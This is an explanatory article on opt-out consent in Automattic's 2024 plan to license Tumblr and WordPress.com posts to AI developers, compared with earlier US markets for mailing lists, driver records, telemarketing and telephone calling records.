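# Consent by default in the sale of user content to AI developers: the Tumblr and WordPress.com case and earlier consumer data markets

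## The Tumblr and WordPress.com sharing setting of February 2024

Consent by default is the practice of treating a person's failure to object as permission. Sellers of personal data have relied on it for decades in markets for mailing lists, telephone records and online advertising. In the 2020s, some operators of blogging services and social networks extended it to the sale of users' posts to AI developers. Developers use these posts as training data, which is the text, images or other material from which they build an AI model.

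On 27 February 2024, Automattic, which owns the blogging services Tumblr and WordPress.com, gave users a setting called "Prevent third-party sharing" that let them keep their public posts from AI companies and other outside partners. If a user did not turn the setting on, Automattic treated that user's public posts as available to share.

The default is what happens to a person's data if the person does nothing. An opt-out rule, such as Automattic's, lets a company use or share the data unless the person objects, while an opt-in rule requires the person to agree first. YouTube chose opt-in for a similar purpose, and its *Your content and third-party training* states that the setting for outside AI training stays off unless video makers turn it on. The two rules differ in their effect on people who don't know about the setting or have no view on it, since anyone else can get the same result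 under either rule.

An AI developer can get public posts by crawling a website or by licensing them from the platform. A crawler is a program that automatically copies web pages. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to copy certain pages, but the file does not block them. Under a licence, the platform hands over the posts by contract, usually in bulk. Licensed data should come with better provenance, meaning the record of where data came from, who had rights in it and what use was permitted. It can also contain more than a crawler would find, because the platform draws it from its own database, which may hold private and deleted material too.

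### The report and the announcement

The technology news site 404 Media first reported the planned sale on 27 February 2024, in *Tumblr and WordPress to Sell Users’ Data to Train AI Tools*. Citing internal documents and a source with inside knowledge, it said Automattic was close to deals with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The documents did not specify which data from each platform would go to which company.

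Automattic responded within a few hours in a statement titled *Protecting User Choice*. The company neither confirmed nor denied the report and named no partner, but said it was "working directly with select AI companies" whose plans fitted what its community cared about: "attribution, opt-outs, and control". It said it would share only public content hosted on WordPress.com and Tumblr, and only from sites that had not opted out.

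Each service also announced the setting to its own users. WordPress.com's staff published *More Control Over the Content You Share* (2024) on the service's news blog, and subscribers received it by email the same day. The title does not mention AI, though the first sentence does. Tumblr's staff posted a similar text, which survives in a copy that the Tumblr user jv reblogged with comments. Both announcements cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as a law that would give people more control over the use of their content for AI. Both presented the setting as an early version of that right for users everywhere.

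These posts are the notice on public record, and a user who followed neither the staff blogs nor the technology press could easily have missed them. In Popular Science's *OpenAI wants to devour a huge chunk of the internet*, Alexis Shore, a technology policy researcher at Boston University, called an opt-out "rather pointless" when the default allowed AI use and most users probably had no idea they could refuse. That was a prediction, and Automattic has published nothing that would test it.

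Automattic applied a different rule to its largest customers. On 28 February WordPress VIP (2024), its hosting business for large organisations, assured clients that their data had not gone into any deal Automattic "may have negotiated", and added, "we will never share your data without explicit consent". Within two days, Automattic had promised its enterprise clients an opt-in rule and told ordinary bloggers to opt out if they objected. An opt-in rule was evidently workable for at least part of its business, although asking a limited number of corporate clients is much easier than asking every blogger and would lose far less content.

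### How the setting worked

Tumblr and WordPress.com users had to opt out separately for each blog they owned. On WordPress.com, they turned on the option in the privacy section of a site's general settings. At launch, Tumblr users needed a web browser because the app did not yet offer the option, Dazed reported. The app has since added it, and *How to opt out in AI training*, a guide from the privacy software company Redact, gives the steps for both the browser and the app.

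Automattic treated users who did nothing as having consented, with one exception. If a user had already asked search engines not to index a blog, the company automatically turned on the new opt-out setting for that blog. This was sensible, since a person who does not want Google to list a blog is unlikely to want an AI company to have a copy. But bloggers who wanted to appear in search results and did not want AI companies to train on their blogs still had to turn on the setting themselves.

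According to the WordPress.com support page *Privacy Settings*, turning the setting on had two effects. Automattic excluded the site's public content from what it supplied to its "network of third-party content and research partners". It also added known AI crawlers to the site's robots.txt file, but warned that "it is up to AI platforms to honor this request".

The crawler policy caused some confusion. Automattic said it already blocked the major AI crawlers by default on all sites. But the fuller text of *More Control Over the Content You Share* said WordPress.com would go on discouraging AI crawlers "save for those with which we partner". Deborah Edwards-Oñoro, a retired web designer, pointed out in Lireo's *WordPress.com, AI Training, and User Control* that this seemed to contradict the setting's label, which said it would stop sharing with partners "including those that train AI models".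 The two statements are consistent if the exception applied to sites whose owners had done nothing and the label applied to sites whose owners had objected. Automattic did not explain this, and users could not ask about it on the announcement because the company had closed comments.

On that reading, Automattic interpreted a user's silence according to whether it had a contract with the AI company that wanted the user's posts. It took silence as permission to share posts with companies that had a contract, but as a refusal when other AI companies tried to crawl the same posts, and it asked their crawlers to stay away.

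The best argument for what Automattic did is that, for posts that were truly public, a contract improves on uncontrolled crawling because it gives the platform a known counterparty to whom it can pass on objections. James Giroux and Jyolsna, writing for the trade site WP Tavern the day after the report, said that any crawler could already reach the content and that a deal only made it "more accessible and manageable". They also objected to the phrase "users' data", which readers could take to mean personal details or credit card numbers. Automattic noted that no law required crawlers to follow a site's preferences. The contract argument supports licensing with some means of refusal, but an opt-in licence would have the same known counterparty.

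Automattic could leave a blog out of the data it supplied if the user had already opted out, but once it had supplied the data, it could only ask partners to remove the blog. A Tumblr employee raised this problem in an internal document on 23 February, four days before the announcement. Andrew Spittle, Automattic's head of AI, replied that the company would regularly notify partners of new opt-outs and ask them to delete the content and drop it from future training. He wrote, "I believe partners will honor this", and based that belief on conversations with them. The public statement made the same commitment, promising to "ask" for removal from "past sources and future training".

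An early objection kept a blog out of the supply altogether, so jv's description of the setting as merely a polite request that OpenAI not use the data is fair only for late objections. Automattic mentioned no audit, deadline or penalty that would make a partner comply. A request covering stored copies and future training also would not affect any model that a partner had already built with the posts.

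### The data compiled from 2014 to 2023

The most damaging part of the original report concerned work that Tumblr staff had already done. 404 Media quoted an internal post by Cyle Gage, a product manager at Tumblr, about an "initial data dump to Midjourney/OpenAI". Staff had run a database query that compiled a list of all of Tumblr's public post content between 2014 and 2023. According to Gage, the query had also swept in material that it should have left out:

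- private posts on public blogs;
- posts on deleted or suspended blogs;
- unanswered asks, which are questions that readers send to a blog and which normally stay private until the blogger replies;
- private answers, which only the person who asked can see;
- posts that count as explicit or "mature" under Tumblr's more recent standards;
- content from premium partner blogs, such as a former Apple music blog, which might include creative work that Tumblr had no right to pass on.

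Gage was unsure how much some of these mattered, writing that the explicit posts "may not be a big deal" and that the terms of old deals with brands were "kinda unknown to me". According to 404 Media, the post left unclear whether OpenAI and Midjourney already had the data Gage described or whether it was being cleaned up before any was sent.

Tumblr's published rules exclude most of this material. The list that Redact reproduces excludes private posts, drafts, messages, unpublished asks, explicit posts, and anything from deleted, suspended or password-protected blogs. It closely matches Gage's categories of what should have been left out, but it does not mention the premium partner blogs. The internal post is evidence that the first attempt to carry out the policy failed, and that someone inside Tumblr noticed.

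The argument that the posts were already public does not apply to these errors. No user had published the private answers or unanswered asks, so an outside crawler could not have copied them. They were accessible only because Tumblr staff were querying the company's own database.

Gage wrote the post before 404 Media published its report, and Automattic announced the setting only afterward, so staff had compiled up to ten years of posts before users had any announced way to refuse. Lawyers and regulators call this a retroactive change, meaning that a company applies new terms to data it collected under older ones. Someone who joined Tumblr in 2014 and stopped logging in by 2018 had posts in the compiled range, could not have foreseen this use, and was unlikely to hear about the setting. Erin Coyle, who teaches media and communication at Temple University, told Popular Science that many people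 signed these agreements "without any idea of where AI would be today".

### The Firehose

For years before the proposed AI deals, Automattic had sold access to users' posts through the Firehose, a continuous stream of new public posts and comments. 404 Media's *A WordPress ‘Firehose’ Allows AI Companies to Buy Access to a Million* brought the trade to wider notice a few days after the first report. Tumblr had its own Firehose.

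The WordPress feed also included posts from sites that Automattic did not host. WordPress is free software that anyone can install on any server, and WordPress.com is Automattic's commercial hosting service for it. Many owners who host their sites elsewhere install Jetpack, an Automattic plugin that adds backups, statistics and other features. One Jetpack feature, Enhanced Distribution, sent a site's public posts into the Firehose. Automattic released it in 2013, and a January 2021 copy of Jetpack's *Enhanced Distribution* support page shows that it was on by default by then. The main settings area had no switch for it, so owners who wanted to turn it off had to find a separate list of Jetpack modules.

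Alexander S. Kunz, a Jetpack customer, asked on the WordPress.org support forum whether the AI deals would include self-hosted sites. Another participant in the thread had managed sites with Jetpack for years without knowing the feature existed, and asked for confirmation that Automattic had gathered posts from them without approval. A Jetpack staff member replied that the company had gathered the content "with approval by accepting the terms of service". This is a purer form of consent by default than the 2024 setting. The owner accepted general terms when installing a plugin, the plugin turned the feature on, and Automattic treated the two together as permission to sell.

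Part of the Firehose trade went through SocialGist, which resells online conversation to firms doing market research, threat intelligence and similar work. SocialGist's customers were downstream recipients, meaning companies that receive data from an earlier buyer. In 2023 this chain began to look relevant to AI. 404 Media found that WordPress.com edited its developer page that September to add that the feed was intended for partners such as search engines and "artificial intelligence (AI) products". SocialGist began to advertise "clean and compliant data" for AI training the same year, and in December it formed a partnership with DataStreamer, a data supplier whose main clients included AI developers. Automattic's list of prohibited uses included crime and government surveillance but not AI training.

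Automattic denied that any of this had put posts into language models. A later version of Jetpack's *Enhanced Distribution* stated that neither Automattic nor its distributors sold the Firehose to companies training large language models or to any generative AI company. Automattic's contracts also barred distributors from selling it to other distributors, under threat of termination and legal action. Brandon Kraft, an engineering director for Jetpack, told Edwards-Oñoro that the Firehose was separate from the new AI sharing, and that the queries for the AI work specifically excluded Jetpack sites.

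The denial is specific, and nobody has published evidence against it. It is consistent with the September 2023 wording, since an "AI product" could be a tool that sorts customer complaints without training a language model. But the denial describes whom Automattic and its distributors sold to, and it relies on contracts that outsiders cannot read. Bloggers had no way to check whether every party kept those contracts. 404 Media could not establish whether WordPress or Tumblr posts reached DataStreamer's customers, because neither SocialGist nor DataStreamer responded. Automattic never answered 404 Media's questions about why it had changed the developer page or how it enforced its terms down the distribution chain.

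The Firehose ended soon afterwards. Automattic told 404 Media that SocialGist would leave that month and the remaining customers in the months after, and that both steps had been "already in motion for different reasons". On 3 April 2024 it removed Enhanced Distribution from Jetpack with version 13.3. By the company's account, neither publicity nor user objections caused the closure, and few users seem to have known about the Firehose.

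### Confirmed, reported and unknown

Automattic has confirmed that it works with AI companies and that its default includes public posts on Tumblr and WordPress.com. In the forum thread that Kunz started, a staff member referred to "our AI partnerships" and described the sharing in the present tense. The support page *Privacy Settings* mentions "various third-party partners who license content", including companies and researchers. Automattic did not name a partner in any of these statements. 404 Media reported that OpenAI and Midjourney were the buyers, based on documents it did not publish in full. Neither company responded when Popular Science asked.

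The public record does not show whether either deal closed, what the buyers paid or agreed to pay, or whether they received the 2014–2023 data in any form. Automattic had a clear commercial motive to look for buyers. Its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, had said in 2023 that Tumblr was losing $30 million a year, as Giroux and Jyolsna noted.

The number of people who objected is also unknown. Even Automattic would have to make some choices before it could state an opt-out rate, the share of eligible people who object. The setting applies to blogs, so a count would measure blogs, not people. It would include blogs that the company opted out automatically because of their search settings, whose owners may never have heard of the new option. Automattic would also have to decide whether the total should include the many blogs that nobody has updated in years. The rate could be low across all public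 blogs but much higher among people who still post.

Automattic excluded WordPress sites hosted on other companies' servers from the AI sharing. It made this explicit only later in the week, when it edited *Protecting User Choice* after Jetpack users had begun to ask. Popular Science put Automattic's reach at about 43 percent of the 10 million most popular websites, but that figure overstates the scale of the sharing because it counts all sites running WordPress software, many of them on other companies' servers.

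### The setting and the crawler controls in November 2026

The sharing setting still exists. Automattic's technical documentation for its Jetpack SEO package, last updated on 20 November 2026, lists the "existing WordPress.com third-party sharing preference" among the options for sites on WordPress.com. The documentation puts this under "sharing consent", but the software stores the value as "prevent_sharing". The system therefore records objections to sharing. If there is no objection, the field is empty and there is no record of agreement.

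On 10 November 2026 WordPress.com added a second kind of control to the single switch of its 2024 setting. *Your Content, Your Terms* (Schimke, 2026) announced search tools that let site owners state preferences for AI crawlers, and directed customers on the Premium, Business and Commerce plans to try them. *WordPress.com lässt KI-Crawler einzeln sperren* (Dobler, 2026), in the German web magazine Dr. Web, also reported that owners can now allow or block crawlers individually. The software treats crawlers that gather training data separately from those that serve answer engines, AI tools that answer questions using current web pages. A site owner may well want to block the first kind and allow the second, because an answer engine can send readers to the site.

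According to Jetpack's *SEO Tools*, self-hosted sites get the new page with fresh installations of Jetpack 16.4 or later. Owners with older installations must switch to it and cannot switch back.

The new controls work by writing to robots.txt, which a crawler's operator can ignore. They also do not govern licensed sharing. Automattic keeps the sharing preference as a separate option, and saving it does not change the individual crawler choices. A WordPress.com customer could therefore block every training crawler on the list, assume that was enough, and still have posts available to Automattic's licensed partners because the older opt-out remained off. The 2026 tools give careful owners finer choices about crawling, but Automattic has announced no change to the licensing default for owners who do nothing.

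### Points of comparison with earlier markets

Companies sold mailing lists, driver records, telephone records and location data under opt-out rules long before AI developers sought blog posts. Those markets ran for years, and lawmakers, courts or device makers eventually changed the default in several of them, so their outcomes are better documented than Automattic's. The earlier markets can be compared with Automattic's case on six features.

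| Feature | Why it matters | Tumblr and WordPress.com |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the default | A seller gains when people do nothing; a legislature or a device maker may have other interests | Automattic, the seller |
| What notice people got | Silence is weak evidence of agreement from people who never heard the question | Staff blog posts, an email to blog subscribers and press coverage |
| Whether old data was covered | People who left the service cannot easily object to a new use | Yes; staff had compiled Tumblr posts from 2014 to 2023 |
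| How many people moved off the default | A rate shows how much the choice of rule decided | Automattic has published no figure |
| Who could enforce the choice downstream | An objection may arrive after the data has left | Automattic promised to ask partners to remove content; users had no direct means |
| What ended or changed the default | The cause may be law, publicity, technology or a loss of commercial interest | No announced change by November 2026; Automattic closed the separate Firehose in 2024 |

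## Mailing lists, driver records and telemarketing, 1971–2003

Mailing lists were an early large market in which companies treated silence as permission. A magazine, catalogue company or charity kept a list of its customers or donors, which the trade calls a house list, and rented it to firms looking for new customers. The renter normally paid per thousand names for a single mailing. Anyone who replied became the renter's customer, and the renter could then rent out that name too. One subscription could put a household on many lists through deals its members didn't know about.

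The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2003), the US consumer protection agency, described a 1994 case in which two companies that sold goods through infomercials had allegedly sold or rented their customer lists to firms marketing shopping and travel clubs. The lists included telephone numbers, credit card account numbers and expiry dates. According to the complaint, the customers neither knew about the arrangement nor authorised it.

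### The Mail Preference Service

The Direct Marketing Association (DMA), the trade body for companies that sell by post and telephone, introduced its Mail Preference Service in 1971, according to Chief Marketer's *A DMA Timeline*. The service was an early central opt-out, a single request or signal that binds, or is meant to bind, many companies. Browser privacy signals, data-broker deletion requests and AI-training signals for websites later used the same idea.

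People who wanted less advertising mail sent their names and addresses to the Direct Marketing Association, which added them to a file. Mailers compared the file with the lists they planned to use and dropped any matches. Interactive Marketing Solutions, which supplies the present version of the file, tells mailers to check all the prospect lists they use against it, and to check their own house lists when they rent them out. The names stayed in the underlying databases, so the service depended on each mailer making the check.

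The DMA had no power over companies outside its membership, and for years it did not require even its members to take part. Before making participation a condition of membership, it asked FTC staff whether such an agreement among competitors would break antitrust law, and the staff saw no problem. According to the Kansas Attorney General's *Register for the Mail Preference Service*, the DMA required members to use the file and encouraged other companies to do so. The guide told people to allow 60 to 90 days after registering, and to enclose $3 for each address if they applied by post.

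The service still exists under the name DMAchoice. The ANA, the advertisers' association that now runs it, charges consumers $8 online or $9 by post for a ten-year registration. Registration covers only offers from companies the person has no business relationship with. Mailers that honour these objections also pay for the file, at $2,850 a year for ANA members and $5,700 for others.

Enrolment in the Mail Preference Service is much less well documented than enrolment in the later telephone registries, so their opt-out rates cannot be compared. Evidence on satisfaction is also thin. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Calling All Direct Marketers to Heed the Fair Information Practices* reported that unwanted mail was the main complaint on the consumer group's hotline in 1994, at nearly a third of calls. When staff suggested the Mail Preference Service, many callers replied that they had already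 joined and that it did not work. People with no complaint had little reason to ring a privacy hotline, so these calls cannot give a failure rate, but they do show that some people made the one request available to them and still received unwanted mail.

### Driver records

State motor vehicle departments had more complete lists than any magazine, because people had to supply their details to drive. States sold these records to marketers and other buyers.

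Congress first restricted the trade out of concern for personal safety. *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)*, a history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, describes the 1989 killing of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. An obsessed fan had hired a private investigator, who got her address from California's motor vehicle records. In 1994 Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act as part of a large crime bill.

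For marketing, the 1994 Act adopted consent by default. As the U.S. Supreme Court later explained, a state could "imply consent" if drivers did not block disclosure when given the chance on receiving or renewing a licence. A driver who had just renewed might not see the form again for years. A note preserved in the U.S. Code (2011) shows that Congress had considered this gap. Congress let states postpone the choice until renewal if they gave drivers another way to object "on their own initiative", though drivers had to find out about it for themselves.

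Congress reversed the rule in October 1999 with the Shelby amendment, named after Senator Richard Shelby. From 1 June 2000, a state needed a driver's express consent to release personal information for marketing. The amendment also covered requests for one named person's record, which the 1994 Act had likewise let states release if the driver had not objected.

Congress left little explanation for the change. The amendment was part of a transport spending law, and Chief Marketer's *DMA Plans to Fight Shelby Amendment* reported in early 2000 that the DMA, which opposed it, still hoped for a full hearing. EPIC describes the purpose only as additional privacy protection. The safety argument behind the original Act seems a stronger reason, at least for requests about individuals. An opt-out rule protects drivers from stalkers only if they notice the form, and those who miss it are in no less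 danger.

South Carolina challenged the 1994 Act as an intrusion on states' powers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Reno v. Condon* in January 2000. The justices held that Congress could regulate drivers' information as an article of interstate commerce. They also held that the Act restricted what states did with their own databases and did not force them to regulate their citizens. The case concerned federal power, so the Court did not need to decide whether silence was good evidence of consent.

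The Supreme Court noted that Wisconsin alone received about $8 million a year from selling motor vehicle information. That figure covers all buyers, many of whom could keep buying without the driver's consent. The statute, in a copy from the Florida Office of Financial Regulation, still permits disclosure to licensed private investigators and to employers checking commercial licences, for example. The loss from marketing sales must therefore have been smaller than total revenue, but how much smaller is unclear. Chief Marketer's *Driver Data Cutoff* warned that the switch to opt-in could cut off the supply of drivers' ages and vehicle details. The trade evidently did not expect many drivers to agree.

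### Objecting to one telemarketer at a time

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, when by its count telemarketers were calling more than 18 million Americans a day. The Act authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to set up a national list of people who did not want sales calls. The FCC recalled in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2002) that it had declined to do so in 1992 because it thought a national list would be expensive and hard to keep accurate, and might expose unlisted numbers.

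The FCC chose company-specific do-not-call lists instead. A company could call any household until someone there asked it to stop, and then had to record and honour the request. A later version of the rule required companies to honour requests for ten years. The approach had some merit because many telemarketers already kept such lists, and people could refuse one company's calls while still hearing from another. But each request bound only the company that received it.

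The volume of calls made this unworkable. An industry study put the number of sales calls that consumers answered at about 16 billion a year. destinationCRM's *A Call To End Them All* gave the number of US residential telephone lines as 166 million, which works out at almost two answered calls a week for each. In its 2003 rule the FTC listed what people had told it about objecting:

- they had to repeat the request to every new caller;
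- companies ignored requests, and people could not check whether a company had removed their names;
- suing for the $500 that the law allowed per violation meant keeping detailed records of who had called and when;
- people who won in court had trouble collecting.

Telemarketers also used predictive dialers, machines that call several households at once and hang up on anyone who answers when no salesperson is free. People who received these dropped calls had no one to ask to stop calling them.

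Private and state do-not-call lists gave consumers some protection from sales calls. The Direct Marketing Association (DMA) had run a Telephone Preference Service since 1985, but the FTC pointed out that it was voluntary and that the DMA could punish only its own members, about 5,000 companies. Florida created the first state list in 1987. In 1989, Oregon and Alaska had telephone companies print a black dot beside the names of people who did not want sales calls. By August 2002, 27 states had passed do-not-call laws. Some lists were free, while Georgia charged residents $5 for a two-year registration. Missouri's free list gathered more than one million numbers in its first year.

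### The National Do Not Call Registry

The FTC opened the National Do Not Call Registry on 27 June 2003. People could register for free by making one telephone call or visiting a website. The FTC's *Do Not Call Registrations Exceed 10 Million* (2003) reported that 85 percent of early registrations were made online. From October, most commercial telemarketers had to remove registered numbers from their calling lists or risk civil penalties of up to $11,000 per violation.

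The legal default still allowed companies to call households that had not opted out. Privacy groups had asked for an opt-in rule, which the FCC rejected in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* (2003) as "overly restrictive on the telemarketing industry". It reasoned that people who found sales calls useful could stay off the list. This reasoning had some merit. The FTC had received about 15,000 comments against a registry, though 44,000 in favour, and telemarketing provided jobs in small towns that had few others.

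In *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld the national do-not-call registry against a free speech challenge, partly because it blocked calls only to households that had asked not to receive them. The court called the registry "opt-in" because people chose to join it, but in data law it would usually be classed as opt-out, because sellers may call anyone who has not objected.

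No comparable take-up figure exists for the company-specific rule, since each company kept its own list and nobody added them up. For the registry, the record is good:

| Date | Numbers registered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First four days, June 2003 | More than 10 million | About 6% of 166 million residential numbers |
| 30 September 2003 | 51,968,777 | About 31% of the same total |
| June 2004 | About 62 million | About 37% of the same total |
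| October 2008 | 172,523,062 | More than 75% of US consumers had registered at least one number |
| 30 September 2025 | 258,515,050 | No matching total |

The first three percentages are approximate and somewhat high, because people could also register mobile phones, which are not counted in the 166 million. Some early entries were also not new objections, since nine million of the numbers registered by late August had come from existing state lists, according to the FTC's *41.7 Million Telephone Numbers Registered on Do Not Call List* (2003). The June 2004 count is from *Telemarketing* (2005), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Farbman's *Has the Do Not Call Registry Turned Out To Be a Survey...* (2005) put the share at 45 percent of landline numbers a year later. The 2008 figures are from *Emerging Best Practice in Do Not Call Registers* (2009), a report by the consultancy Galexia.

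The latest total, from the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), is 258.5 million telephone numbers, not people, because one person can register several. Since 2008 registrations have not expired, and the FTC removes a number only after a telephone company has disconnected it and given it to someone else at a different address. Some entries therefore record choices people made twenty years ago.

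The registry soon made the industry's own list redundant, and in November 2006 the Direct Marketing Association stopped accepting new consumer registrations for its Telephone Preference Service in most states.

### Compliance with the registry

Early surveys suggested that the registry worked. In two polls that the GAO reviewed, about 90 percent and 87 percent of registered people reported fewer sales calls. The GAO questioned how well either poll represented the country, because one did not use a probability sample and the other had a low response rate. Nobody had measured calls before the registry opened, so the reduction could not be calculated precisely. Even with these limits, the polls were better evidence of improvement than the Mail Preference Service could show.

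The registry also dealt well with downstream recipients because it regulated calls rather than the sale of telephone numbers. A telemarketer who bought a number still had to check the registry before dialling, however many times companies had resold the number.

The National Do Not Call Registry worked on companies that obeyed the law. Cheap internet calling later let others place huge numbers of recorded calls from abroad under false caller IDs. Monthly complaints to the FTC about such robocalls rose from about 63,000 in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in fiscal 2017, then fell to about 92,000 in 2024 and rose to 133,000 in 2025. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) explains that a recorded sales call is illegal without written permission whether or not the number is registered, so these figures are an imperfect measure of compliance with the registry. Since 2003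 the FTC has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals over unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million.

The registry does not cover charities, political campaigns or surveys, and a company may call a registered customer for 18 months after a purchase unless the customer tells it to stop. The FTC acknowledges that many people do not know about this exception and mistake these calls for violations.

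### Defaults, effort and awareness

The telephone case gives the clearest evidence that effort keeps people from opting out. The law treated households that had not objected the same way before and after June 2003, and Americans' opinion of sales calls cannot have changed much over one weekend. Yet people registered more than ten million numbers within four days once a single free request would cover most callers. Some of them had no doubt complained to individual companies before, but a telemarketer who had taken the silence of the rest as agreement would have been wrong about a great many of them.

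Besides changing the effort required, the registry was enforceable and very well publicised. In autumn 2003, a federal judge in Denver declared it unconstitutional, and the Los Angeles Times (2003) covered the dispute that followed, which must have made still more people aware of it. Bizcommunity reported a poll of 300 people in which nearly half of those who knew about the registry had joined within three days. That is hard to reconcile with the official count. If ten million registrations came from half of the people who knew about the registry, only about one household line in eight belonged to someone who had heard of it. More likely, the poll reached people who were unusually keen to join.

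In *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?*, Varian, Wallenberg and Woroch matched registered numbers to local population data. Sign-up was higher in areas with higher incomes and more education, and lower where more residents were Latino or lived in households with little English. Poor awareness of the list could explain this, but so could telemarketers calling some areas more than others. Almost 60 percent of direct marketers had joined a do-not-call list, compared with fewer than half of US households, according to a survey of readers of the trade publication Direct that appeared in Chief Marketer's *Don't Call DMers Either*.

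The DMA's preference services suggest that letting people opt out with a single request is not enough. Both the mail and telephone services offered this for years, but people who had joined the telephone service told the FTC that it reduced their calls without stopping them. The services lacked the Do Not Call registry's legal force and publicity, and no available comparison separates the effects of those two differences. The mail service is an even weaker comparison because unwanted mail is easier to ignore than a ringing telephone.

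Lawmakers changed the default itself only for driver records. In states that had relied on the 1994 opt-out rule, marketers could obtain the records of drivers who did nothing through 31 May 2000 but not after, whether or not those drivers knew about the law. The change of rule does not show how many drivers would have objected, or how many would later have agreed. The DMA had offered people ways to opt out since 1971 but fought the amendment that would have required states to ask them first, which suggests it expected few to agree.

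## Telephone and bank records, 1996–2009

The DMA could only guess how many people would agree to marketing if asked first. The telephone company U S West ran a trial in which it asked some of its customers, and the FCC received the results before deciding in 1998 what should count as a customer's approval. In 2001, banks and other financial companies sent out more than a billion privacy notices, and those that shared data with outsiders treated silence as permission. In both markets, industry and its critics drew opposite conclusions from the same figures.

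### Calling records and the 1998 rule

A telephone company keeps records of whom its customers call, when and for how long. Under American law, these records are customer proprietary network information, or CPNI. The term also covers the plans and features a customer pays for, but not the names and numbers in a directory. A company can use the records for sales, for instance to find households that make enough long-distance calls to want a cheaper plan. The FCC later quoted a law journal article by Julie Tuan on the private details a company could infer from them, including who a customer's friends are and when the customer is likely to be awake and at home.

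The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let telephone companies use customers' records to provide the service that had generated them. For most other purposes they needed "the approval of the customer", but Congress did not say whether silence counted as approval. Under the FCC's earlier rules, which covered only the largest companies, it usually did. The main exception was that some companies had to get written permission from business customers with 20 or more lines. Automattic later made a similar distinction, using an opt-in rule for large clients and an opt-out rule for everyone else.

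*CPNI Guidelines* (1998), issued by the FCC, reversed the general default. A company still did not need permission to use a customer's records to market a kind of service the customer already bought from it, such as local, long-distance or mobile calling. It needed the customer's express written, oral or electronic agreement to use them to market other kinds of service.

The Department of Justice's 2000 brief, *Competition Policy Inst. v. U S West, Inc*, sets out the FCC's reasoning. The FCC argued that "approval" ordinarily means "an informed and deliberate response", which a customer who has not read a notice cannot have given. It also wanted to protect new competitors. Established companies held years of calling records, and under an opt-out rule they would collect more approvals because customers did nothing.

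### The U S West trial

U S West tried three ways of asking customers for consent, and the results depended heavily on the method. The Tenth Circuit set out those results in *U.S. West, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999).

| How U S West asked | Result |
|---|---|
| It called the customer | 28% agreed, 33% refused, and 39% hung up or asked not to be called again |
| The customer had contacted the company about something else | 72% agreed |
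| It wrote to the customer | 6–11% of residential customers and 5–9% of business customers responded |

The law professor Fred Cate and the economist Michael Staten used the trial to argue against opt-in rules in *The Fallacy of "Opt-In"*, a paper for the National Retail Federation, a trade group. Drawing on the telephone companies' court brief, they put the cost at almost $30 for each customer contacted. U S West needed an average of 4.8 calls per household to reach an adult who could consent, and it failed to reach one household in three. The percentages for the three outcomes of outgoing calls add up to 100, so they must leave out the households that U S West never reached. If a third of households were missing from those figures, the opt-in rate was 28 percent of the people asked but about 19 percent of all the households U S West tried.

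Cate and Staten's objection is serious, since customers who would have welcomed an offer also bore the cost of the extra calls. But that cost comes from cold calling, and asking customers who are already on the line should cost far less. Those customers also agreed far more often. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because people who call a company may like it more, or may want its help and prefer not to refuse. Even so, a 72 percent consent rate is hard to reconcile with Cate and Staten's description of opt-in as a default of "no information flow".

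U S West said customers had responded poorly to its calls because they disliked marketing. The FCC thought it "equally plausible" that many customers valued their privacy and did not want the company to use their records for anything beyond their existing service. It added that U S West's explanation, even if true, would not support opt-out, because customers who refused to give consent because they did not want sales pitches presumably did not want the company to use their records to prepare those pitches.

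The Tenth Circuit majority found the FCC's reading of the figures unconvincing. It said they might show only that many people were indifferent to the privacy of their calling records or disliked marketing in general, and that the FCC had offered no other support for its reading.

The majority was right that the trial did not prove a widespread concern for privacy. The 39 percent who hung up or asked for no more calls gave no answer about their records, and refusals outnumbered agreements by only 33 percent to 28 percent. But the trial was no better as evidence that customers were willing. Roughly nine in ten of those who got a letter did not respond, so nobody knew what they thought. An opt-out rule would have counted them all as agreeing, and an opt-in rule would have counted them as refusing.

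### The free-speech ruling of 1999

U S West challenged the rule as a restriction on its speech to its own customers, and the Tenth Circuit struck it down in August 1999 by two votes to one. The government had argued that the company could still say anything to anyone but could not use calling records to choose whom to address. The majority answered that speech needs an audience as well as a speaker, so the government restricts speech when it limits how a speaker chooses an audience.

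The judges then applied the usual American test for rules on truthful advertising, which requires that the government have a substantial interest and that the rule directly advance it and restrict no more speech than necessary. The majority doubted that the FCC had identified a substantial privacy interest but assumed for the sake of argument that it had. The majority found no evidence of actual harm, partly because the FCC had written that sharing records within one company raised little concern.

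The FCC lost because it had not adequately considered an opt-out rule, which would have restricted less speech. The government replied that some people "feel strongly about their privacy, yet would not bother to opt-out", but the majority dismissed this as speculation. The Do Not Call registry, which the same court upheld in 2004, later provided evidence of such behavior for sales calls.

Judge Mary Briscoe, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had required approval and that U S West had not challenged the Act. She argued that approval implied a knowing decision, which only the opt-in rule could ensure. The majority replied in a footnote that it was not recommending opt-out, only faulting the FCC for failing to weigh the alternatives properly. The full court voted six to five against rehearing the case. The Department of Justice called the ruling wrong but advised the Supreme Court not to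 take the case, since the FCC could still write a new rule and support it with better evidence.

### The bank notices of 2001

Congress had meanwhile chosen an opt-out rule for financial companies. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required them to send customers a notice of their privacy practices every year. With some exceptions, a company had to let customers opt out before it shared their non-public information with unaffiliated firms. The Act did not require an opt-out for sharing within a corporate group. *The Economics of Financial Privacy* (Lacker, 2001) notes that financial companies had argued for the opt-out default.

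The first notices were due by 1 July 2001. Bank Director's *Putting a positive spin on privacy* (2002) gave their total cost as more than $2 billion.

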